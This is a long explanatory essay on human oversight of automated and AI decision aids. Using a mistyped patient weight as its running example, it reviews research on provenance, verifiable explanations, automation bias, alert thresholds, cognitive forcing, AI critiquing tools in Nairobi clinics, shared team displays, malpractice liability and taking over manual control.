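The marked line exposes the error, because it has the same number as the line above it but a different unit. (A dash stands for something left out, and "ex:" marks details that the hospital would define for itself.)

No nurse would read this during a drug round, but software could turn it into a line under the dose, such as "154 kg, typed by hand; scale showed 154 lb". It could also compare the units and hold back the dose until someone confirmed the weight.

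The model records when one activity produced an entity separately from when another activity used it. If the scale had produced the reading in March and the calculator had used it in December, the gap would be obvious. The model also separates using something from deriving a result from it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, a calculator might open the patient's weight, fail to read it and use a standard adult weight instead. Without its last line, the record would not show which weight the dose came from.

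However, W3C's model defines how to structure records without specifying what hospitals must include. It makes most times optional and has no standard field for an instrument's operating mode, so a record can follow the standard and still omit the item that would have revealed the mistake.

The record can also begin too late to reveal a mistake. If the scale isn't connected to the hospital's computers, the typed weight is the first entry, and there is no earlier one to check it against. It still helps to know that somebody typed it. Suppose staff type 100,000 weights and enter 1% of them in pounds by mistake. If one patient in 100 weighs 154 lb, about ten of the 1,000 mistaken entries will read "154 kg". If one patient in 10,000 weighs 154 kg, about ten of the correct entries will read the same. With these invented but not absurd figures, a typed "154 kg" is as likely to be wrong as right.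 If a scale that measures only in kilograms had sent the number directly, nobody could have made this mistake, and the weight would probably be correct.

### Explanations and checkable advice

An explanation gives the reasons the inputs lead to the advice. For the dose, it could be "The patient weighs 154 kg and needs 0.1 mg per kilogram, so give 15.4 mg." The reasoning is sound, but the weight is wrong, so the dose is 2.2 times too high. Because this explanation includes the weight, a nurse who has seen the patient could notice the error. A more general explanation, such as "Heavier patients need larger doses," would also be true but wouldn't help the nurse notice it.

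Correct provenance does not guarantee a correct recommendation. An AI can miss a tumour even when the mammogram comes from the right patient and the right machine, with every setting correct.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the advice. Its main example is a maze. An AI system reports that there is a way through, and the user has to decide whether it is right. Without an explanation, she must either trust the system or solve the maze herself. If the system draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the maze may still have a solution, but she knows she has to look for one.

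Even a poor adviser would be useful if people could always tell when it was right. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time on her own and gets advice from an AI that is right 10% of the time. If she accepts only its correct answers and works out the rest herself, her accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

They also sorted 29 earlier tests of AI explanations by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In all five tests where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, people working with the AI did better, but this was also true when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so it is unclear whether the explanations added anything.

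The pattern is very clear, perhaps partly because Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were public. Mazes and trivia questions are also unusually easy to check, whereas no explanation, however good, lets anyone verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

On their account, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer, as long as it helps people check the answer. Provenance, however, has to be accurate. A plausible but invented source for a weight would be worse than none, because it would give people a reason not to check.

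Evidence since 2025 is mixed. Quotations helped people in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, as Fok and Weld would expect. But explanations lowered people's standard of evidence in Benk and Miller's puzzles, and the 46 physicians in the 2026 experiment accepted wrong advice more often when it came with a citation.

The result for citations is the hardest to reconcile with the argument, because a citation should make advice easier to check. Perhaps the physicians took the citation as a sign that the advice was sound and didn't read the source. If so, Fok and Weld could still be right about what makes an explanation useful, but designers could not assume that people will use an explanation to check the advice.

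### The effort of checking and objecting

Some advice takes much more work to check than other advice. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed experiments in which people could both verify the automation and do the task by hand. They found 890 papers and kept 40, six of them about health care. They rated how complex it was to verify the automation's output in each task.

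Lyell and Coiera's review found automation bias even among people with a single task, typically when they were making a diagnosis and the advice was complex to verify. The usual view had been that the bias occurs only when people have several tasks at once. The finding does not contradict the 1993 experiment in which people with nothing else to do monitored automation well, because noticing malfunctions on a simple display is easier than working out whether a diagnosis is correct. The review's evidence is weak, though, because few of the studies reported whether people with automation made significantly more errors than people without it.

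People may also find an error and decide that objecting is too much trouble. The experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite had less alarming results than their summary suggests. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures from tables in company reports, but the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors. Each participant saw ten tables, each with the AI's figure on the same screen.

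Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. Bengio and colleagues mention the missed errors but not the unchanged accuracy.

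The extra typing therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling correct from incorrect. That can still be harmful, because on a ward it's usually better to query ten correct weights than to miss one that leads to an overdose. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, so it may be unwise to rely on incentives to offset the effort.

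The experiment mainly measured the effort of objecting, since both groups had the same evidence. The two kinds of effort overlap because people who must supply the right figure also have to find it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them. A hospital could similarly let a nurse press "query this weight" without first reweighing the patient.

The types of error that participants caught offer some support for Fok and Weld. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those from the wrong row or column, which they could check against the table. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules about which emissions to count. The table was always on the screen, but participants also had to understand the rules to catch this last type of error. Some of this gap would presumably exist without an AI, and Beck and colleagues had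 no comparison group working without one.

People also weigh effort when they work with AI on creative tasks. *OmniScribble* (2026) describes a study in which eight people made animated sketches with an AI system whose decisions they could inspect and repair. They accepted most of its proposals, but five stepped in at least once, when the improvement seemed worth the effort. They preferred to fix small errors in position by hand, because asking the AI to start again could spoil the parts that were already right. A dosing system could similarly let staff correct the patient's weight and then recalculate the dose, without making them re-enter the whole prescription.

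### Confidence that changes from case to case

A display can also show the software's estimate of how likely each recommendation is to be correct. This estimate takes far less effort to read than the evidence, and people can use it to judge when a check is most likely to find an error.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with an aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own performance.

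Pilots who were given the aid's updated confidence stalled significantly less often and judged the aid's reliability more accurately. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if that response wasn't working. The pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability had no information from it about which recommendations to doubt.

This is good evidence for showing confidence that varies with the case. It does not show whether displaying confidence works better than displaying the measurements behind the advice, since neither group saw those measurements instead. The benefit also depends on the displayed confidence falling when the aid is likely to be wrong.

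Faulty inputs can break that link. Software normally calculates its confidence on the assumption that its inputs are true. Let c be that confidence and r the chance that the inputs really are true. If false inputs always lead to wrong advice, then:

P(advice is right) = r × c

Suppose the dosing software is 98% confident that 15.4 mg is right for a patient of 154 kg. If somebody typed the weight, and half of all typed entries of "154 kg" are wrong, the chance that the dose is right is 0.5 × 0.98 = 49%. The software would show 98% whether or not the patient really weighs 154 kg. Similarly, the GPS unit on the Rosco Poplar kept reporting good accuracy when the position it gave was more than a kilometre out.

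Provenance is useful to the software as well as to the nurse. The software could lower its confidence when a weight is old, typed by hand or a standard figure, but only if the program that calculates the confidence receives these details. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, point out that people need to adjust their trust when a system's performance changes and when advice conflicts with other sources of information. A confidence figure can't reflect a conflict with a source that the software doesn't use.

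### How much to put on the screen

Showing all this provenance could overload people. A patient on ten drugs would have 60 items of provenance, nearly all of them unremarkable, and a nurse who has to read past them may miss the dose. Designers can keep provenance always visible, let people open it on demand, or show it only when something seems wrong.

| When provenance appears | Main advantage | How it can fail |
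|---|---|---|
| Always | Nobody has to look for it | It crowds the screen, and people stop noticing it |
| On demand | The screen stays clear, and the full record can be available | People who trust the advice do not open it |
| Only in exceptions | It draws attention to a likely fault | People tire of warnings, or take silence to mean that all is well |

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) shows the weakness of relying on users to look up information themselves. In the experiment, 120 medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system with a built-in drug reference. The researchers told them that the system's alerts could be wrong and that they should trust the reference if the two disagreed. In cases where students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when there were no alerts, 18.2% when the alerts were correct,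 and 26.6% when the alerts were incorrect.

When the software failed to warn about a dangerous drug, fewer students opened the reference for that drug than when they had no software. Even among students who looked up a drug after a false alarm, 45.9% followed the alarm, although the reference contradicted it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which reports the main results of the same experiment, notes that earlier attempts to help people verify automated advice had little success.

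Showing provenance only in exceptional cases means people don't have to decide when to look, but they may come to ignore the warnings. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* describes how clinicians who receive too many irrelevant alerts start to override relevant ones as well. The software also has to recognise the exception. It can flag a weight that is missing or a year old, but it may treat a wrongly entered "154 kg" as ordinary, and the nurse would then see a wrong dose with no warning.

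A person's behaviour could be another trigger for showing the source. Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, note that many researchers have studied continuous transparency but few have studied how to detect that someone trusts a system too much or too little. A system that could detect this might show the source of the weight to a nurse who had accepted 50 doses in a row without looking at one.

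Constant visibility avoids these problems but does not guarantee attention. The letters "DR" were on the Royal Majesty's receiver for more than a day without the crew noticing. Constant display probably works best when the text is very short, appears next to the advice, and can be compared with something the user knows. A nurse can compare "154 kg, typed by hand" with what she knows of the patient, but she has no way of knowing whether "Version 4.2" is a good version.

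A sensible compromise would be to always show the weight and its source, add a warning if the weight is old, invalid or substituted, and keep the rest of the record a click away. The software version would mostly be useful to the pharmacist or engineer who investigates a mistake. If an update had introduced a faulty dosing rule, they could use the version number to find every patient who received a dose based on it. They could also trace every other dose the software had calculated from a wrong weight, including any that a nurse had not yet given.

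## Making disagreement visible

A second scale can reveal that the first is broken, which provenance cannot do because the record of a wrong reading can look normal. If one scale shows 154 kg and the other 70 kg, at least one is wrong, and a person can see this without knowing anything about the drug or the software. People can make the same kind of comparison between their own judgment and a system's advice, or between conclusions colleagues have reached separately.

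### Two sensors, three sensors and a shared fault

Two sensors can reveal a conflict, but their readings alone don't show which one is wrong. *Full Scale Evaluation of How Task-Based Overview Displays Impact Operator Workload* (Spielman, Hill and colleagues, 2016) describes such a conflict in a nuclear plant simulator. An instrument measuring pressure in the reactor's cooling system suddenly dropped to the low end of its scale. The control system responded to the false reading by sounding alarms and switching on heaters. A redundant indicator kept working, and the researchers expected the crew to use it to work out that the first instrument had failed. The crew could also look for other evidence, since a real pressure loss that large should affect more than one instrument.

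With three sensors, software can use the middle reading. If three scales show 70, 71 and 154 kg, the middle reading is 71, and it would still be 71 if the third scale showed 500. A single faulty scale can't push the result outside the range of the other two, and the software can also report which scale disagrees so that someone can repair it.

Comparison and voting both fail when one cause affects several sensors. If two of the three scales are set to pounds, the readings are 154, 154 and 70. The vote then selects 154 and marks the only correct scale as faulty. If all three are set to pounds, they agree and nobody gets a warning. A different kind of evidence, such as the patient's weight at her last visit, would be a better check than a fourth scale from the same storeroom, which might well have the same setting. The autopilot on the Royal Majesty had the same weakness, because the two positions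 it compared came from one compass and one speed log.

### When should an alert sound?

Sensors that work properly also disagree slightly, so designers have to decide how large a difference should trigger an alert. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, and each has random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of σ = 1. If the errors are independent, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = √2 ≈ 1.41. The alert sounds when the difference is greater than 4 in either direction. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of a false alarm in one comparison is:

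P(false alarm) = 2 × [1 − Φ(4/√2)] ≈ 0.0047

Now suppose a fault adds 5 to one sensor's readings. The difference is then 5 on average, and the alert sounds unless noise brings it below 4:

P(detection) ≈ Φ((5 − 4)/√2) ≈ 0.76

If faults affect one comparison in 10,000, an alert that catches 76% of faults and gives a false alarm in only 0.47% of comparisons will still be wrong most of the time. A million comparisons include 100 with a fault. The alert catches 76 of them but also gives about 4,700 false alarms, so only 1.6% of alerts are real. An operator who ignored every alert would be right more than 98% of the time but would miss every fault.

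One remedy is to sound the alert only when two successive differences exceed the threshold. If the noise is independent between comparisons, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.0047² ≈ 0.000022, and the chance of detecting a fault that lasts for both comparisons falls to 0.76² ≈ 0.58. The table compares several rules, each with a million opportunities to sound the alert, 100 of them during a fault.

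| Rule | Faults caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One difference above 4 | 76 | 4,680 | 1.6% |
| Two in a row above 4 | 58 | 22 | 73% |
| Two in a row above 4, in the same direction | 58 | 11 | 84% |
| One difference above 6 | 24 | 22 | 52% |

Raising the threshold to 6 removes as many false alarms as requiring two differences in a row, but it catches fewer than half as many faults. The main drawback of the two-in-a-row rule is delay. If the fault continues, the alert sounds after about three comparisons on average, instead of 1.3. That hardly matters for a bathroom scale that someone checks every morning, but it could matter for a collision warning. Similarly, the "AOA DISAGREE" message on the Boeing 737 MAX could appear only after the sensors had disagreed for ten seconds.

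The improvement depends heavily on the noise being independent from one comparison to the next. A gust might disturb an aircraft's sensors for several seconds, long enough to affect consecutive comparisons. If half of all false exceedances repeat at the next comparison, the two-in-a-row rule gives about 2,340 false alarms instead of 22, and only about 2% of alerts are real. Designers therefore need to know how long disturbances last, and may have to leave more time between comparisons.

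### Judging before seeing the advice

A person can provide a second check on a system only if her judgment doesn't come from that system. Cognitive forcing designs aim to preserve this independence, for example by asking users to record an answer before they see the system's advice or by making them wait for it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that these designs reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than simply showing explanations did.

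However, people tended to trust and like a system less when it led to better performance. The designs also mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy thinking hard. An organisation that lets staff choose an interface may therefore end up with one that protects them less. The staff who most need a prompt to think may also benefit least from it.

Later evidence is mixed. In a study by Schlicker and colleagues, judging first did not help participants who classified heart sounds. Zhang and colleagues also point out that judging first leaves people without support while they form their first answer.

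The software could also use those first answers to count how often a doctor and the AI disagree, and alert her to a run of disagreements like the one in the heart-sound experiment.

### Evidence for several answers

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which would help people evaluate several hypotheses instead of recommending one answer. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, he argues that recommendations do not fit the way people make decisions and take control away from them.

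For the patient with the wrong weight, a system like this could set out the evidence for two hypotheses.

| Evidence | If she weighs 154 kg | If the 154 is in pounds |
|---|---|---|
| The record says "154 kg" | Expected | Also expected, because the form adds "kg" to any number |
| She weighed 71 kg last month | Almost impossible | Expected |
| She is 1.63 m tall | Body mass index of 58, which is rare | Body mass index of 26, which is common |

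A recommendation-only display would show just "Give 15.4 mg," but here the same record gives the nurse good reason to doubt the weight. For this to work, the system has to include the hypothesis that the weight is wrong. If it compares only different drugs for a patient of 154 kg, the evidence may be thorough and still not reveal the mistake. It is also unclear whether such tools improve decisions in general, since they did not make people more accurate in Benk and Miller's puzzles.

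Zhang and colleagues describe two medical designs that leave the judgment to the clinician in other ways. One directs pathologists to parts of an image that may contain a tumour, without showing whether the software has classified them as tumour. Its designers set it to mark too many areas rather than too few, so that a pathologist who finds nothing in the marked areas can be fairly confident about the rest. That confidence is justified only if the software almost never leaves a tumour unmarked. The other design, for sepsis, suggests laboratory tests that would reduce uncertainty about how the patient's condition will develop. A new test result might settle a disagreement between a doctor and the software that a longer explanation of the software's output might leave unresolved.

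Software can also show every workable option, as the Delft helicopter display did by shading all the safe turning points. Some pilots in the airport experiment suggested a simpler version that would only mark each airport as suitable or unsuitable. A pilot whose preferred airport was marked unsuitable could then ask which limit had ruled it out.

The software let pilots edit its criteria, such as the amount of fuel that should remain after landing. When it did not recommend the airport they wanted, a few pilots relaxed the criteria they thought unimportant to see whether the recommendation would change. If it did, they took this as confirmation, but it was weak evidence because they had adjusted the criteria until their choice passed. One pilot could not get the software to recommend his choice and thought about his decision further.

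### Hints can steer people too

Continuous support highlighted possible problems at each airport without recommending which airport to choose. It did not reliably stop pilots from overlooking the traffic at Hanover when Hamburg airport closed.

| Display | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table of airports only | 1 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
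| Continuous support and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Zhang and colleagues found a significant increase over the plain table only for pilots who had recommendations alone. The groups are so small that the difference between four and six pilots could easily be due to chance. Still, these results give little reason to think that removing the recommendation is enough.

Colour may partly explain this. The system highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was one of the better choices. Pilots considered the wet runways unimportant, but many found the red hard to ignore. Pilots who saw the plain table mentioned the runways briefly or not at all. Although the highlighting was accurate and did not recommend an airport, it seems to have made Hanover more attractive.

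Continuous support was more useful when pilots could plan ahead. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Pilots with both kinds of support decided about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Many of them had already picked Casablanca in case of an urgent problem, so they could compare the recommendation with their own plan, whereas pilots without a plan had to start from the recommendation and look for faults in it. Preparation did not help in this way when Hamburg closed, because most pilots had planned for an emergency that required a quick landing.

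### A system that criticises the plan

A critiquing system lets the person make a plan and then comments on it, so its advice is about a disagreement from the start. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report testing such a system in 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

The clinics rely on clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine and often work without a senior colleague to consult. As they typed their notes, a tool called AI Consult sent the notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which returned comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Officers did not have to ask for comments and could ignore them. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer who said the tool made her refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed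 the diagnosis and started treatment.

The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 without it. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

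The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. Some clinics contributed many more patients to one group than to the other. Kawangware, for example, had 329 patients in the tool group and 24 in the comparison group. If patients at some clinics tend to do worse whoever treats them, this imbalance can make the raw rates misleading. The adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

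The notes improved more clearly. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to agree that the diagnosis and treatment plan were appropriate when the officer had used the tool (odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71). In an earlier study of nearly the same tool at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, Korom and colleagues (2025) found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors over 39,849 visits. Better decisions may not change outcomes much in primary care, where most patients recover anyway. The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care, since an officer who writes down more of her reasons will look better to a reviewer even if she gives the same treatment.

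Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings, called red alerts. The experts rated about 92% as safe and appropriate and about 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Officers followed none of the advice in only 232 cases, so they must have followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified ones. Presumably the experts objected mainly to officers leaving out part of good advice.

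Here people made too little use of a mostly reliable critic, which is a different problem from automation bias. However, the review covered only cases with a red alert, so it can't show how many errors the tool failed to flag, or whether officers took the absence of an alert as approval.

A critic that reads the officer's notes also works from any mistakes in them. It can flag a treatment that doesn't fit the recorded symptoms or an expected examination that is missing. But if someone types "154 kg" for a woman who weighs 70 kg, the critic may also calculate a dose of 15.4 mg and find nothing wrong. To catch this error, it would need an older weight, a direct reading from the scale or another source unaffected by the typing mistake.

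### Screens that a whole team can see

Crews in old control rooms could all see the same panels, and designers have tried to give crews in newer rooms some of the same advantages. *Group-View Displays for Enhancing Crew Performance*, from 1995, described four ways a large shared display could support a team. These were based on research on teamwork and shared computer systems, not on tests of a display.

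Idaho National Laboratory tested a large overview screen in August 2017 with a crew of three licensed reactor operators. The crew started up a simulated turbine three times, once with their plant's existing controls, once with new digital controls, and once with the digital controls plus the overview screen. The screen showed the most important values, such as the turbine's speed and vibration.

| Controls | Time to start the turbine |
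|---|---|
| Existing analogue controls | 42 min 49 s |
| Digital controls | 38 min 24 s |
| Digital controls and overview screen | 34 min 44 s |

The crew used the three versions in this order, so practice may account for some of the 19% reduction. But they had already rehearsed the procedure thoroughly at their own plant, which left less room for improvement. Their ratings of workload and awareness did not differ significantly between the versions, and they preferred the old controls.

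The operators' comments about the overview screen bear more directly on shared checking. They could read it from across the room, even when a colleague was standing in front of the controls, and they said it helped the supervisor follow their work. Eye-tracking showed that the turbine operator looked at a wider range of instruments when the screen was present. He may have been checking its values against the main boards, as the plant's procedures require for some digital readings. This would be a useful habit, because one indicator on the overview screen turned out to be unreliable, and a large screen can show a wrong value to everyone in the room.

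Spielman and colleagues tested overview displays with seven former Navy reactor operators. The crews worked through simulated emergencies with and without the displays, and their measured workload and awareness did not differ. But these measures also did not differ between simple and complex emergencies, so they may not have been sensitive enough to detect a benefit from the displays. Of 14 comments on the displays, 13 were positive, and four mentioned using them to validate information about the plant.

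Neither project measured whether crews caught more errors with an overview screen. The mimic screen that Savchenko and colleagues proposed would meet a different need by showing what each operator is working on. The idea is plausible but has not yet been tested. A crew might benefit from both screens, since an overview could show that a valve is in the wrong position and a mimic screen could show that a colleague is about to move it.

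### Sharing evidence but judging separately

A shared screen gives a team common evidence, but the first person to state a conclusion can still influence everyone else. A pilot interviewed by Zhang and colleagues said that a captain should not name a favourite airport before hearing from the first officer, who would probably just agree. "Let the other one say it so that there is redundancy," the pilot said.

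A hospital team could apply this to a high-risk drug in four steps:

1. The team puts the observations on a shared screen, including the patient's weight, where it came from and her blood results.
2. The nurse, the pharmacist and the doctor each record a dose or a query before they see the software's dose or each other's answers.
3. The screen shows all the answers side by side.
4. If the answers differ, the team looks for the observation or rule behind the difference, and someone checks it at the source.

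Suppose the pharmacist and the doctor both write 15.4 mg, but the nurse, who helped the patient out of a chair that morning, questions the weight. She might have kept quiet if the discussion had begun with the pharmacist's dose. Instead, her query is on the screen, and the quickest way to settle it is to weigh the patient again rather than debate the dose. If all three accept the weight, however, they will all agree on an overdose.

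Researchers have tested some parts of this procedure. Berger and colleagues found that separate judgments, with a second person to break ties, were more accurate on average than judgments by people who were shown the AI's answer. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* describes a similar arrangement in which an AI and a person each read photographs of the back of the eye, and disagreements go to arbitration. This required much less human reading than having two people read every image, and diagnostic performance was comparable in some settings. The puzzle teams studied by Natali and colleagues came closest to using the whole procedure, but it did not make them more accurate. None of these experiments tested a working clinical team with a planted error in the shared observations.

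Discussing disagreements may take little time. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites studies in which radiologists disagreed on 1% to 3% of chest X-rays, in collections that resembled everyday practice. At that rate, two radiologists who read 1,000 images would have 10 to 30 to discuss. Most of the added time would go to having the second person read the other 970 or more. A low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that errors are rare, because two readers often miss the same things.

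### The cost of disagreeing

People may hesitate to record a disagreement if a court could later use it against them. In November, Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) described experiments published over the previous year and a half on how juries might treat doctors who overrule AI.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first of them. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented lawsuits, in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a sign of lung cancer. The researchers varied what participants learned about an AI system. These are the results for the brain bleed:

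| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | About 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | About 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | About 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so participants were judging the disagreement with the AI as well as the mistake. They may have had some reason to, because a radiologist who dismisses a specific warning has had a better chance to find the abnormality than one who never received a warning. But participants who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against a radiologist who had disagreed with it, which suggests that others had assumed the AI was nearly always right.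 That assumption would be badly wrong in the sensor example, where more than 98% of the alerts from the simplest rule were false.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same research group gave 282 people the brain-bleed case again, this time with an AI that always found the bleed. About 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, but only 53% did when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Recording a judgment before seeing the advice may therefore protect doctors legally, even where it doesn't make them more accurate.

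It could also have the opposite effect, because a doctor who first writes down the correct diagnosis and then changes it to match a wrong AI leaves a record of having first been right. The experiment did not test this situation or, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), cases the AI misses. Its participants also gave individual opinions on a short description, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and experts and then deliberate. Michael Bernstein of Brown, who led the research, says in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that perceptions of AI and liability are changing quickly.

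If doctors expect this kind of judgment, they have a reason to act on the AI's warnings even when they think the warnings are false. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about "defensive medicine", in which clinicians order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves. The extra tests can be expensive and make patients anxious. The legal pressure favors ordering them, because a patient who has had an unnecessary scan is presumably much less likely to sue than one whose cancer went undetected.

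The American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to protect physicians when AI products they used as intended injure patients. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the association also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to take responsibility for harmful errors by AI products they require doctors to use. These proposals would mainly help a doctor who followed bad advice. The radiologist in the experiments had rejected good advice, and might have had good reasons at the time. A law that protected doctors who follow AI but not those who overrule it in good faith would give doctors another reason to agree with it.

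## Taking over when the system fails

A nurse who rejects a computer's recommended dose must work out the right one herself, which the software normally does for her. She has to use whatever information is still available, and her patient may not be able to wait.

### Six steps and a deadline

Take the woman who weighs 154 lb but whose record says 154 kg. Her nurse has already started an infusion of the recommended 15.4 mg. Recovery then involves six steps:

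1. Notice the failure. The nurse suspects that the dose is too high for this patient.
2. Identify what is still trustworthy. The pump and the dosing rule are fine, but the weight may not be.
3. Obtain the evidence. She weighs the patient.
4. Decide. She works out that the dose should be 0.1 × 70 = 7 mg.
5. Act. She resets the pump.
6. Correct what the earlier advice caused. She fixes the record and looks for other doses that depended on it.

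The first five steps have to fit into the time before harm:

t(notice) + t(identify) + t(evidence) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

The sixth has a separate deadline for each decision that the wrong weight affected, such as another drug due at noon.

If the pump delivers 15.4 mg evenly over an hour, the patient will have received her full 7 mg after 60 × 7/15.4 ≈ 27 minutes. Suppose that harm begins there, although with some drugs the doubled rate would be dangerous from the start. With invented but plausible times, the nurse's progress might look like this:

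| Step | Weight on the screen | Weight hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 min | 20 min |
| Identify | 2 min | 6 min |
| Obtain evidence | 8 min | 8 min |
| Decide | 4 min | 4 min |
| Act | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | 25 min | 39 min |
| Drug received by then | 6.4 mg | 10.0 mg |

Hiding the weight makes the nurse miss the deadline by 12 minutes, and the patient gets 3 mg too much. But she could pause the pump as soon as she becomes suspicious. Even with the weight hidden, she could do this after 21 minutes, when the patient has received 5.4 mg, and then take her time over the remaining steps. If a pause is safe, she only has to notice the problem and stop the pump before the deadline. In the real alteplase case from Pennsylvania, noticing alone took about 50 minutes.

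Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Some things are not safe to stop, such as an aircraft in flight or a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure. People can take over if the process will tolerate several minutes of thought. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

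### Out of the loop

People who have been supervising automation are often slow or clumsy when they have to do its job themselves, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about industrial plants, attributed part of it to the loss of manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Such skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner. The expert also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job is hardest.

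An operator who takes over when the system fails may also not know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. In an emergency, the operator has to act without that understanding or use scarce time to develop it.

This gets worse as automation improves, because operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also worried that the operators of her day were relying on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire. She based her argument on earlier studies and industrial experience and did not test it with an experiment.

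In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions in a specialised field, and then had it fail. Poor situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive processing. If so, showing the evidence on screen is only part of the remedy, because people can watch accurate readings without working anything out from them.

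### Returning to manual work

Manzey and colleagues in Berlin used their simulated spacecraft to test how well people managed after losing an aid. They gave 42 engineering students one of three versions of the aid. The first only diagnosed faults, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student had confirmed them. Another 14 students had no aid. Everyone worked by hand for 40 minutes, then the aided groups had their aids for two hours, and then everyone worked by hand for another 40 minutes.

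After losing their aids, the students diagnosed about as many faults correctly as they had at the start, and did so faster, probably because of practice. The groups differed instead in how well they controlled the damaged system during repairs. Students who had carried out the actions themselves kept the oxygen level in range considerably better than at the start, while those whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse than at the start.

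Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, and it concerns only one of three measures. Two hours is also a short time to lose a skill. An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which they discuss, even found that people recovered better after using a more automated aid, apparently because they had spent longer checking its diagnoses. However, the groups worked under different time pressure.

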